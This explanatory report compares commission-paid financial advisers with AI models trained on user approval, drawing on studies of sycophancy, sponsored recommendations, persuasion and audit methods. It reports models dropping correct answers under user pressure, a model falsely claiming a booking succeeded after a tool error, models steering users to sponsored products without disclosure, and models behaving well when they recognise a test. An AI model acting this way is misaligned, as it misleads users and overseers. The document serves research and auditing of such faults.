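| Client | Is the client making a mistake? | Adviser paid by commission | Assistant trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money into last year's best funds | Yes | **Encourages it, since every move is a sale** | **Praises it** |
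| Holds a lot of their employer's stock | Yes | Criticises it and offers funds instead | **Praises it** |
| Holds low-fee index funds | No | **Criticises them and offers costlier funds** | Praises them |
| Holds cash | Depends on their needs | Urges them to buy funds that pay a commission | Praises their caution |

Each incentive produces clearly bad advice for two of the four clients, but only the returns-chaser gets it from both. Commissions lead to bad advice when it is profitable, even if the client started with a sound plan, whereas an approval signal leads to bad advice when the client is mistaken, even if nobody profits. The holder of employer stock is therefore better off with an adviser paid by commission, though the replacement funds may be expensive, and the index investor is better off with one rewarded for approval.

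The errors also differ in their consequences. Suppose the index investor has $100,000 in funds that charge 0.2% a year, and the investments earn 6% a year before fees. After 20 years, the money would grow to about $309,000. In funds that charge 2.4%, it would grow to about $203,000, so an adviser who talks the client into switching costs the client about $106,000.

Praising a client's employer stock causes no such loss by itself, because the client already held the stock and the assistant only failed to point out the risk. The praise does harm if the client would otherwise have sold some of the stock. That may be common, since people who are sure of a plan have less reason to ask about it.

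The assistant's answer to the client with cash is the hardest to predict, because someone who asks what to do with $100,000 has given it no opinion to agree with. An approval signal then favours whichever answer sounds most appealing, and that answer may be good advice. Real assistants also won't praise every plan, because their training rewards accuracy too. The table shows only the direction of each incentive.

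The first objection is therefore right about steering, because an assistant with nothing to sell has no reason to talk an index investor out of a good portfolio. Steering accounted for most of the bad advice in the Indian insurance experiments, so those results can't be used to estimate how much harm approval signals do. But an approval signal can encourage catering even when there is no product to sell. The assistant also can't make a sale by correcting a client who holds too much employer stock, so it lacks the incentive a commissioned adviser would have to do so.

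### What happens when the payment stops

The second objection is about timing as well as money. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the adviser compares the two commissions before each recommendation, so if the seller makes them equal, the bias disappears at the next meeting.

An assistant makes no such comparison, and it receives no reward once it is in use. If the company stops collecting ratings, a model that has learned to agree with false beliefs 64% of the time continues at that rate. Further training with a neutral reward might not lower the rate either. If that training penalises departures from the model's current behaviour, rather than its original behaviour, nothing pushes the model to change. The company has to reward the model for correcting false beliefs or return to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

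A habit that an assistant learns from user ratings also appears in conversations that nobody rates. An adviser, by contrast, has little financial reason to flatter someone who cannot buy anything. Meta's users put heart reactions on very few messages, but training on those reactions made goodbyes more common in the model's answers generally.

The difference in timing matters less over a longer period. Companies update their assistants often, and each update can use the latest ratings. A year of updates could move an assistant towards what users reward, much as a new pay scheme moves a sales force towards what it pays for, although the assistant changes only when the company retrains the model.

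The financial interest belongs to the company, so the argument doesn't require the model to want anything. The form of that interest depends on how the company earns money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, access for developers who pay by use, and advertising. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee is worth keeping but costs more to serve the more they chat, so subscriptions reward retention more than engagement. Payment by use rewards engagement directly. So does advertising, because each conversation is another chance to show an ad.

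Advice can be conflicted even if whoever gives it isn't thinking about the money, as can happen with human advisers.

### Advisers who took their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared how Canadian financial advisers invested their own money with how their clients invested. Advisers who recommended expensive funds only for the commission would be expected to buy cheaper ones for themselves. Most instead invested like their clients, trading often, chasing returns, diversifying too little and preferring expensive, actively managed funds. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable market investments.

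A 2018 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues describes the data, which came from two firms with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no fiduciary duty. On average, the funds in their own portfolios charged 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. Advisers also received commissions on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them, but the two groups' performance was nearly equal after accounting for this.

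The researchers give several reasons to doubt that the advisers bought these funds as a sales pitch, so that they could tell clients they owned them too. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it. The most persuasive portfolio would have been an exact copy of what the adviser was urging the client to buy, and the average adviser would have earned more by holding it. Advisers instead chose funds with even higher fees and even stronger recent performance.

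The advisers also kept most of their trading habits after they left the industry and no longer had anyone to impress. An earlier draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues, from 2016, used a slightly different sample and compared the same advisers before and after they left. Of six trading habits, only returns-chasing declined by a statistically significant amount. The fees on their funds fell by 0.13 percentage points, but this was because they changed the types of asset they held. Within each type, they still chose funds that were about as expensive as before.

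The researchers do not rule out conflicts of interest. Some advisers in the sample may have been cynical, and advisers elsewhere may behave differently. Experts in other fields do sometimes get better deals for themselves than for their clients. The 2018 draft cites a study of American estate agents, who left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more.

Commissions could still lead to sincere bad advice by affecting who becomes an adviser. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that a firm with poor incentives might hire people who honestly believe in expensive products. This could not explain their own results, because the advisers ran their own practices and the firms did little to screen them. Their survival depended instead on attracting enough clients. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of staying in business for another year,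 compared with 81.2% for those with five clients or fewer. The job does not seem to have taught advisers their habits either, since their trading did not change systematically from before they joined the industry to when they left.

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, much as this kind of market selection does with advisers who keep their clients. If 40% of advisers sincerely recommend active funds, and their higher earnings multiply their odds of being the adviser a client meets by 1.63 each year, they make up 64% of advisers after two years. Clients then hear different advice, though no adviser has lied or changed their mind. The figures match those for the model trained at β = 2 because the formula is the same.

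A trained model is therefore more like the sincere Canadian advisers than a cynical salesperson in that its behaviour doesn't depend on expecting a reward. The behaviour continues when the rewards stop.

### Whether a sycophantic model has the right answer

The resemblance is weaker for knowledge. Tuck School of Business's *Does Financial Advice Cost More Than It Should?* quotes Melzer's reasoning that one of the clearest tests of whether advisers do what they think is right is how they act on their own behalf. A model has no savings to invest, but a researcher can run a similar test by asking the same question with the user's opinion removed and seeing whether the answer changes.

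Sycophantic models often fail their version of the test that the Canadian advisers passed. When a user pushed back, the open models that Yang and colleagues studied often abandoned correct answers they had just given. Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's rating of a piece of writing changed with the user's stated opinion of it. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model told users that it had bought their ticket even though the booking tool had just returned an error.

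The influence also runs in opposite directions. The advisers in the Canadian data gave bad advice by passing their own beliefs on to clients, whereas a sycophantic assistant repeats the user's beliefs back to the user. The identity of a client's adviser explained more about how the client traded than the client's age, income and risk tolerance did. Clients whose adviser died or retired took on habits of the new one.

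A model that writes the wrong answer doesn't necessarily still have the right one somewhere in its network. A user's objection is also evidence, and it might lead the model to change its conclusion, as a confident colleague's disagreement might lead a person to. Only measurements of the network's internal activity could show whether the model has changed its conclusion or is writing something that contradicts it. Yang and colleagues, and Papadatos and Freedman, measured internal activity, but they looked for signs of agreement rather than for the correct answer, so their results don't settle the question.

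The booking experiment is harder to explain as an honest change of conclusion, because the user hadn't claimed that the booking went through. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and the model gave a false report rather than agreeing with a user's belief. The experiment shows that approval signals can teach a model to contradict information it has been given, though not that ordinary sycophancy works this way.

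### Advertising in ChatGPT

Both objections assume that nobody pays when a user buys something, and in 2026 that became less true. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the company was extending ads to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion. Its chief financial officer put it at $3 billion by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

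The latest figure is projected from a busy shopping period, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion a year. Even $3 billion a year would be only $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An adviser who sells one $100,000 annuity at a 5% commission earns $5,000, as much as the ads would bring in from 2,000 users in a year.

These ads are not commissions on the assistant's advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which reviews companies' public documentation, finds that the companies take a cautious approach, using clearly labelled sponsored units. It describes ChatGPT's ads as appearing below answers, for eligible users of the free version and the low-cost Go plan. Google's ads may appear above, below or, in some countries, within the AI-written summaries in its search results.

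OpenAI also selects ads separately from writing answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model interprets the conversation and helps find suitable ads, while another system writes the reply. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the advertising system considers several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the space. Similarly, when a newspaper prints an ad for a fund beside an article on pensions, the advertiser pays for the space, and the writer gets nothing if a reader buys the fund.

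Separating ads from answers protects individual answers from advertisers, but the company still has an interest in how much people use the assistant. A free user who comes back every day used to be mainly a cost, or at best a possible subscriber. That user now brings in a little money with each visit, and more if the conversation is about something to buy. Advertising can therefore make approval signals more valuable to a company even if no advertiser influences an answer.

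### Purchases made through assistants

A fee on each purchase made through an assistant would be much closer to a commission, because the company would be paid only if the user bought something. Several companies have built assistants that could earn money this way. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets users buy products within its service. In May 2026 Google introduced Universal Cart, a shopping hub where AI agents can recommend products. It also introduced technology that lets agents complete purchases on their own.

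Amazon's assistant has the most obvious conflict of interest. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites for people using the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon combined it with other features in Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products using a customer's shopping history and preferences. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that Amazon has reasons to keep customers in its app and to favour its advertising partners. Amazon does not tell customers how the assistant weighs its own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect its recommendations. The brief shows that customers would have no easy way of knowing whether Amazon steers them, but not that it does.

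Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not, according to Owens and Law (2026) in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. Owens and Law treat this as a sign that such assistants push people to spend, but customers with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help. Giving Sparky to some customers at random would show how much of the gap it caused.

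Assistants are also moving into financial advice. Owens and Law report that OpenAI announced a partnership in May with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, to offer guidance based on a user's income, debts and spending. An assistant with that information is in much the same position as the adviser with the $100,000 client. Whether it has the same conflict depends on whether anyone pays for what it recommends.

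### What models do when a sponsor pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if companies stop separating ads from answers. They had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. Each model had to choose between an unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

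Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

When a user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The Boston advisers treated clients who already had good index funds the same way. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time.

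A sponsorship instruction avoids both objections. It gives the assistant a product to promote, and the company can add or delete the instruction without retraining the model. Some models seemed to consider the chance of a sale, as an adviser would. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the expensive one just 21% of the time on average, and Wu and colleagues link this to the models inferring that someone without the money was unlikely to buy.

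The models also differed from advisers in how they responded to the size of the commission. The researchers set it at 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare, and fitted a formula to the models' choices to measure how strongly each responded to the company's earnings and to the user's cost. Most models responded to the user's cost, but their response to the size of the commission was inconsistent. An adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model would have become more biased as the commission rose. The assistants seem to have been following an instruction to favour certain airlines more than calculating what that was worth. The researchers caution, however, that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could make little difference.

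Instructions could also reduce sponsored recommendations, though not reliably. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests did so in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually made more of them, often at rates above 90%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a request from the user worked better. Adding about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The exception was harmful products such as predatory loans, where a table comparing the options is little help if the user shouldn't buy any of them.

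### How people respond to a selling assistant

Those experiments involved no real customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, knowing they would receive the one they chose. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading models.

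| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to persuade people to choose them | **61.2%** |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

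Placing sponsored books first in a chat did not significantly change how often people chose them compared with search. Having the assistant persuade people nearly tripled that rate, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. This suggests that keeping ads out of the assistant's own words, as OpenAI says it does, matters a great deal. The comparison isn't exact, since an ad below an answer differs from the first item in a list of recommendations.

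It is harder to say how much the persuasion harmed people. Participants could keep the book or swap it for $1, and those whom the assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded participants who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the rest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) observes of this line of research that moving someone to a different product doesn't necessarily make them worse off. In the Indian insurance experiments, by contrast, the product that paid the adviser was far worse value for most of the clients who needed cover.

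Participants who chatted with an assistant reported higher overall satisfaction than those who used the search page, including when the assistant was trying to sell them something. But they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A company that judged the selling assistant by user satisfaction would have preferred it to the search page, so approval signals may offer little protection against steering once an assistant has something to sell.

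## How do detection and scale differ when one model advises a billion people?

Human advisers each have their own habits, employer and contract, whereas ChatGPT's users all talk to copies of the same few models. A model's answers vary with chance and with what the user has said before, but everyone who talks to the same version is using the same trained network. An assistant's faults are therefore easier to find than an adviser's, but each fault also reaches far more people.

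### What an outsider can inspect

A commission is a term in a contract, so a regulator or researcher can read it. For example, they can tell from the Indian commission caps alone that savings-linked policies could pay advisers far more than term insurance. The advice itself is harder to observe because an adviser usually gives it to a client in private. Researchers have to train and pay test clients, which limited the Boston study to about 250 visits and the main Indian experiment to 557.

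A test client also can't return to the same adviser the next day with the same finances and the opposite belief, so Anagol and colleagues had to compare averages across visits. They could show that Indian advisers catered to clients' beliefs on average, but not what a particular adviser would have told the same client if that client had held a different belief.

An assistant's incentive is hidden because companies seldom publish how they weight their reward signals, but anyone can question the model. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) audited seven current models with 47,264 requests, at a total cost of about $98, or a fifth of a cent each.

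At that price, even rare faults are cheap to find. If an assistant endorses a certain bad plan one time in a thousand, a tester who asks about the plan 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one endorsement. The test would cost about $6 if the answers are as short as those in the audit. Finding an equally rare fault among human advisers would take 3,000 visits, more than five times as many as in the main Indian experiment.

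### A paired test, step by step

A paired test asks the same question twice and changes only what the user claims to believe. Here is how one might work for a user who wants to chase returns:

1. Write a fixed set of facts. The user is 45, has $100,000 in a broad index fund, and asks whether to move it all into last year's best-performing fund.
2. Make two versions. One stops there, and the other adds, "I'm convinced this fund will do best again."
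3. Send each version 200 times, always in a new conversation, so that no answer can influence the next.
4. Have a grader who can't see the question record whether each answer endorses the move.
5. Compare the gap between the versions with the variation among answers to the same version.
6. Repeat the test with other users, other plans and other wordings.

Suppose the assistant endorses the move in 12% of answers to the plain version and 46% of answers to the version with the belief. The gap is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so chance can't explain it.

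The gap might still be reasonable, because someone's confidence in a fund could be evidence that they know something about it. *BASIL*, a method for measuring sycophancy, controls for this by adding a version of the prompt in which someone else holds the belief. If the assistant endorses the move 20% of the time when the user's brother-in-law is convinced and 46% of the time when the user is, most of the increase depends on who holds the belief rather than on the information it carries. Across the models it tested, *BASIL* (2025) found that the user's own belief shifted answers more than a third party's.

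Bakshi and colleagues used a US survey that had asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave each model the facts about 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. When the researchers sent an identical prompt twice, the recommended share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

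That result alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, because how much risk to take is partly the client's decision, and good advice should reflect it. But the audit shows how precisely a paired test can isolate the effect of one sentence in a conversation.

### Tests on financial questions in 2026

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether objections from users, or information about them, could steer eight models away from correct answers about company accounts. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. In some trials, the user said the model's answer was wrong and asked it to try again. In others, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In a third set, the model instead received a profile of the user that contradicted the right answer.

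The table shows how often the models were right on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

| Model | No pressure | User says the answer is wrong | User also proposes a wrong answer | Profile contradicts the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 72% | **45%** | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | **24%** |
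| Average of all eight | 84% | 77% | 71% | 40% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the losses from open disagreement as low to modest. That fits the average but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost nearly half its accuracy when the user proposed a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 improved slightly when told it was wrong, perhaps because users objected to every first answer, including the mistaken ones. The user profiles reduced accuracy far more. The paper gives a second figure, 45%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a contrary profile. A neutral profile, such as one stating that the user likes brief answers, left average accuracy at 83%, so the harm came from the content of the other profiles.

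The profiles were a severe test because an AI model wrote them after seeing the right answer, with instructions to sway the assistant. One described a senior analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating a company's growth rate too high, and who could decide whether the firm kept using them. Giving in to that analyst is sycophancy. Another profile said that the user's team always calculated one ratio with a simplified formula. A model that used the team's formula may only have been doing what a good colleague would, but it should still have mentioned the choice. On FinanceBench, models acknowledged the profile's influence in only 23 to 49% of answers.

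These were professional questions with answers in the accounts. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied personal ones. About 1,000 US adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers sent these to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year from age 22. In the simulation, nearly all of them ended up owning shares, mostly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the actual respondents owned none. Virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30.

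An assistant that only told people what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to give this advice. The answers also raised subjects that users had not. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but 84% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. But the study did not vary what users believed, and someone who asks an open question about where to put savings gives the assistant little to agree with. The study therefore shows that the ordinary advice is fairly sound, but not what happens when a user is already convinced of a bad plan.

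Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for a subtler kind of deference. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, debts and other characteristics varied independently, had four OpenAI models build a portfolio for each, and then worked out which characteristics predicted the portfolios. If s₁, s₂ and so on are each characteristic's share of the predictive weight, the concentration of the model's decisions is

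s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A model that relied equally on ten characteristics would score 0.1, and one that relied on a single characteristic would score 1. For the share of money in equities, income hardly mattered, while the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's heavy reliance on risk tolerance gave it a score of 0.78.

An adviser is supposed to consider whether clients can afford a loss as well as whether they say they are willing to risk one. The models mostly relied on what clients said they were willing to risk. This is milder than sycophancy, since the clients had made no mistake, but it is consistent with the results with user profiles. Users who argued about a fact swayed the models less than descriptions of who the users were and what they wanted.

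Nobody could have found this pattern by reading one portfolio, because each looked reasonable alone. Auditors of human advisers have the same problem, and they can't solve it by asking one adviser about 1,000 clients in an afternoon.

### What a paired test can miss

The Indian researchers could hide the purpose of their visits from advisers, but a model may recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 5 often can. Pairing the questions doesn't prevent this problem. A model that behaves well whenever a request looks like a test will answer both versions honestly, so the gap disappears and the assistant passes. Requests written by ordinary people, like those Choukhmane and colleagues collected, should be harder to recognise than neat profiles.

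Most tests are also shorter than the conversations that matter. Bakshi and colleagues, like Ross and Lo, asked for advice in a single exchange, but a regular user may have told an assistant about a marriage, a job and a dislike of banks over several months. Twenty facts, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations. A tester can try only a few of them, and only the company has users' real conversation histories.

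A longer conversation can make advice better or worse. In another experiment, Bakshi and colleagues had clients pick the wrong statement about risk. When the models advised immediately, this mistake moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 points on average. When the script had the assistant first ask about the change and the client admit the mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. Real clients may be less clear. The researchers also supplied the question, so the experiment doesn't show that assistants would ask it on their own.

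Many financial questions have no agreed answer. Paired tests partly avoid this problem, because a tester can see that advice has changed without knowing which version was right. But the tester still needs some idea of how much the user's statement ought to matter. For tolerance of risk, Bakshi and colleagues estimate this from how consistently people answer the question. Let ρ be the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions, and R² the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and similar facts predict. When someone's answer changes, an adviser should revise the estimate of that person's real attitude by this fraction of the change:

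λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the US survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33, which means that a client who moves one step up the scale has probably become only about a third of a step bolder. The models' advice shifted 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this would justify.

The estimate treats every change of answer as noise, although some people's attitudes must have changed between 2007 and 2009, during a financial crisis. It also assumes that the advice a model gives when told that the answer is very reliable reflects the model's standard for how attitudes should affect portfolios. If ρ were 0.8, the models would have overreacted by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. No comparable formula exists for how much a user's faith in a crypto coin should affect advice.

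An assistant can pass a paired test while giving bad advice, as long as the advice is the same whatever the user believes. Finding that fault requires judging the advice itself.

Companies also can't leave detection to their users, who often mistook flattery for objectivity in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Even an attentive user doesn't see the answer that a different belief would have produced. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point. Repeating an identical request typically moved the recommended equity share by 6.5 points, so no one could have noticed the bias in their own conversations.

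### From a rate to a count

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra. Individual users return to it more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so any fixed number of conversations per person is only an assumption. Suppose it is five a week, and that one conversation in a thousand contains a seriously sycophantic answer. This rate is also invented, though it is close to Anthropic's estimate of how often Claude might severely distort a user's beliefs. Then

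1.2 billion users × 5 conversations × 1/1,000 = 6 million conversations a week

That is more than 300 million sycophantic conversations a year. If only one conversation in fifty is about money, 120,000 of the sycophantic conversations each week would be about money. Yet a typical user would get a sycophantic answer on any subject only about once in 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Users who noticed the fault would see it as a rare annoyance, even though it would be a very large problem for the company.

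Someone choosing between the assistant and a human adviser should compare how often each gives bad advice, because a large count doesn't make the assistant worse. The Indian advisers gave bad advice to about three-quarters of clients even when those clients needed term insurance and believed in it. At that rate, the 120 million weekly conversations about money would produce 90 million pieces of bad advice instead of 120,000. The count matters more to a company or regulator deciding how much effort to spend on a fault that looks negligible as a percentage.

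### Second opinions

A client who doubts an adviser can consult another one. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. If each endorses a bad plan with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is r, the chance that both endorse it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. Two advisers whose mistakes are unrelated would both endorse the plan only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 20%, so the second opinion adds no information. Asking the same model the same question in a new conversation comes close to a correlation of 1, because the two answers differ only by chance variations in wording. Two friends who compare what ChatGPT told them may also wrongly treat its answers as independent opinions.

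Human advisers' mistakes are also related. The advisers in the first Indian pilot visits all gave the same bad advice, so a client could have heard it at one office after another. A shared commission system can push thousands of separate advisers toward the same advice, much as shared training makes one model's answers to different users similar.

Asking a different company's model might be better, because it may well disagree with the first about how much risk to take. A study described in King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) gave the same ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 professional advisers and nine models. The advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. Most versions of the models chose more cautious portfolios than the advisers did, but some newer ones recommended more risk, and one version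 of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern.

Models from different companies may still favour the same kinds of shares. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* that several models favoured large companies with recent gains and a lot of press coverage. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all did so, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026), and a version of ChatGPT kept 18 to 20% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia. The four companies train their models separately, but on much of the same news.

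Sycophancy is particularly hard to escape by asking a second assistant, because the user's own stated opinion prompts it. Someone who tells the second assistant, "I'm convinced this fund will do best again", invites the same agreement as before. The same is true of a financial adviser who caters to clients' opinions. A second opinion is more useful if the person asks without revealing which answer they prefer.

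Sycophantic errors also affect a whole population differently from a shared tendency to recommend Nvidia. If half of an assistant's users believe that a share will rise and half that it will fall, a sycophantic assistant encourages both groups, and their trades partly cancel out. When most users hold the same belief, as in a bubble, it encourages most of them to trade in the same direction. An assistant that recommended Nvidia to all its users would push them towards buying it even when they disagreed about whether it would rise.

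### How misconduct is spread among advisers

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, assembled the public records of about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Their measure of misconduct included fraud convictions, regulators' penalties and complaints that ended with a payment to the customer. In a given year, 0.60% of advisers had a new case of misconduct, and 7.28% had at least one on their record.

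The misconduct was concentrated among certain people. Of the registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more cases. Egan and colleagues compare this with what bad luck alone would produce. They could follow advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first case, so at 0.60% a year the share with a second one would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2%

Adviser misconduct was also concentrated in certain firms. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

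Clients could avoid much of the misconduct by looking up advisers in BrokerCheck, a free public database, and choosing ones without a record. Many probably don't know it exists. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with older and less educated populations.

With financial advisers, a client's risk depends heavily on who gives the advice, so it helps to avoid bad individuals. An assistant's users all get the same model, and only the person asking and the subject vary, so their risk may depend more on who they are. Simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat only a small, susceptible group badly. In that case, the most vulnerable users would learn little about their own risk from a public record of the assistant's average behaviour.

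The misconduct figures can't be used to estimate how many advisers cater to their clients, because agreeing with a client's poor plan is usually legal and a client pleased with the advice is unlikely to complain. Catering could be much more common than recorded misconduct, and the Indian results suggest that it is in some markets.

### Correcting everyone at once

About half of the advisers with a new case of misconduct lost their jobs within a year. Of those, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, and they tended to move to firms that employed more people with misconduct records. A firm that dismisses such an adviser therefore protects its own clients but may put another firm's clients at risk.

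A company, by contrast, can correct every copy of its assistant by changing one model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. How quickly the company detects a fault can matter as much as the fault's size. In the earlier example, a fault that affects 6 million conversations a week would affect about 3.4 million in total if the company fixed it after four days, and 312 million if it took a year.

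A single instruction can change how an assistant affects people's beliefs. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had participants who held a financial misconception discuss it with a chatbot that was instructed either to correct it or only to discuss it. A comparison group did an unrelated task. Relative to that group, the chatbot instructed to correct the misconception moved beliefs about 49 points towards the truth on a scale from −100 to 100. The other chatbot had no average effect, but 27.6% of its users became noticeably more convinced of their misconception, against 10.8% of the comparison group.

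A company could apply the better instruction for all its users overnight. But the chatbot in the experiment was told which belief was mistaken, and an ordinary assistant has to work that out. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with common financial misconceptions, its answers were sometimes yes and sometimes no.

A flawed correction also affects everyone. Bakshi and colleagues added one line to the prompt warning the models that people's answers about risk are not very reliable. This made most of the models' advice steadier, but it also raised the average share of money they recommended putting in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any financial risk. Some of those clients may have been more cautious than they needed to be, but the models applied the warning to all of them, including the ones who meant what they said.

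## Would the remedies for commissions work on approval signals?

A company can quickly change its assistant for every user, but it has little reason to if users like it as it is. Financial regulators have faced the same problem with advisers whose clients are satisfied with unsuitable products. They have required advisers to disclose commissions, banned commissions, encouraged clients to shop around and imposed duties of loyalty. Regulators could apply versions of all four remedies to AI companies.

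### Disclosing one commission in India

On 1 July 2010, the Indian insurance regulator began requiring advisers to disclose their commission on unit-linked plans, which combine life cover with an investment in shares. Advisers already had to disclose the total charges on these plans, so the only new information for clients was how much of those charges went to the adviser. Anagol and colleagues sent test clients to ask about unit-linked plans shortly before and after the change.

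Before the disclosure rule, advisers recommended a unit-linked plan in 80 to 90% of visits. Afterwards, the weekly figure immediately fell to between 40 and 65%. After adjusting for differences between the two sets of visits, the fall was about 19 percentage points. But advisers mostly switched to whole life policies, which paid high commissions they still didn't have to disclose, and they recommended term insurance no more often than before.

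The later visits included more advisers from the state-owned insurer, and the fall was statistically significant only among advisers selling for state-owned companies. The researchers also had some randomly chosen test clients ask about commissions, but this made no difference to the recommendations. Anagol and colleagues caution that a rule covering every policy might have worked better, because advisers could not have switched to policies with undisclosed commissions.

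A rule on AI training could fail in the same way. A company that had to disclose its use of thumbs-up ratings could train on conversation length instead. It could also keep users' reactions out of training and use return visits to choose between finished versions of the model. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover every approval signal, both in training and in choosing between versions.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

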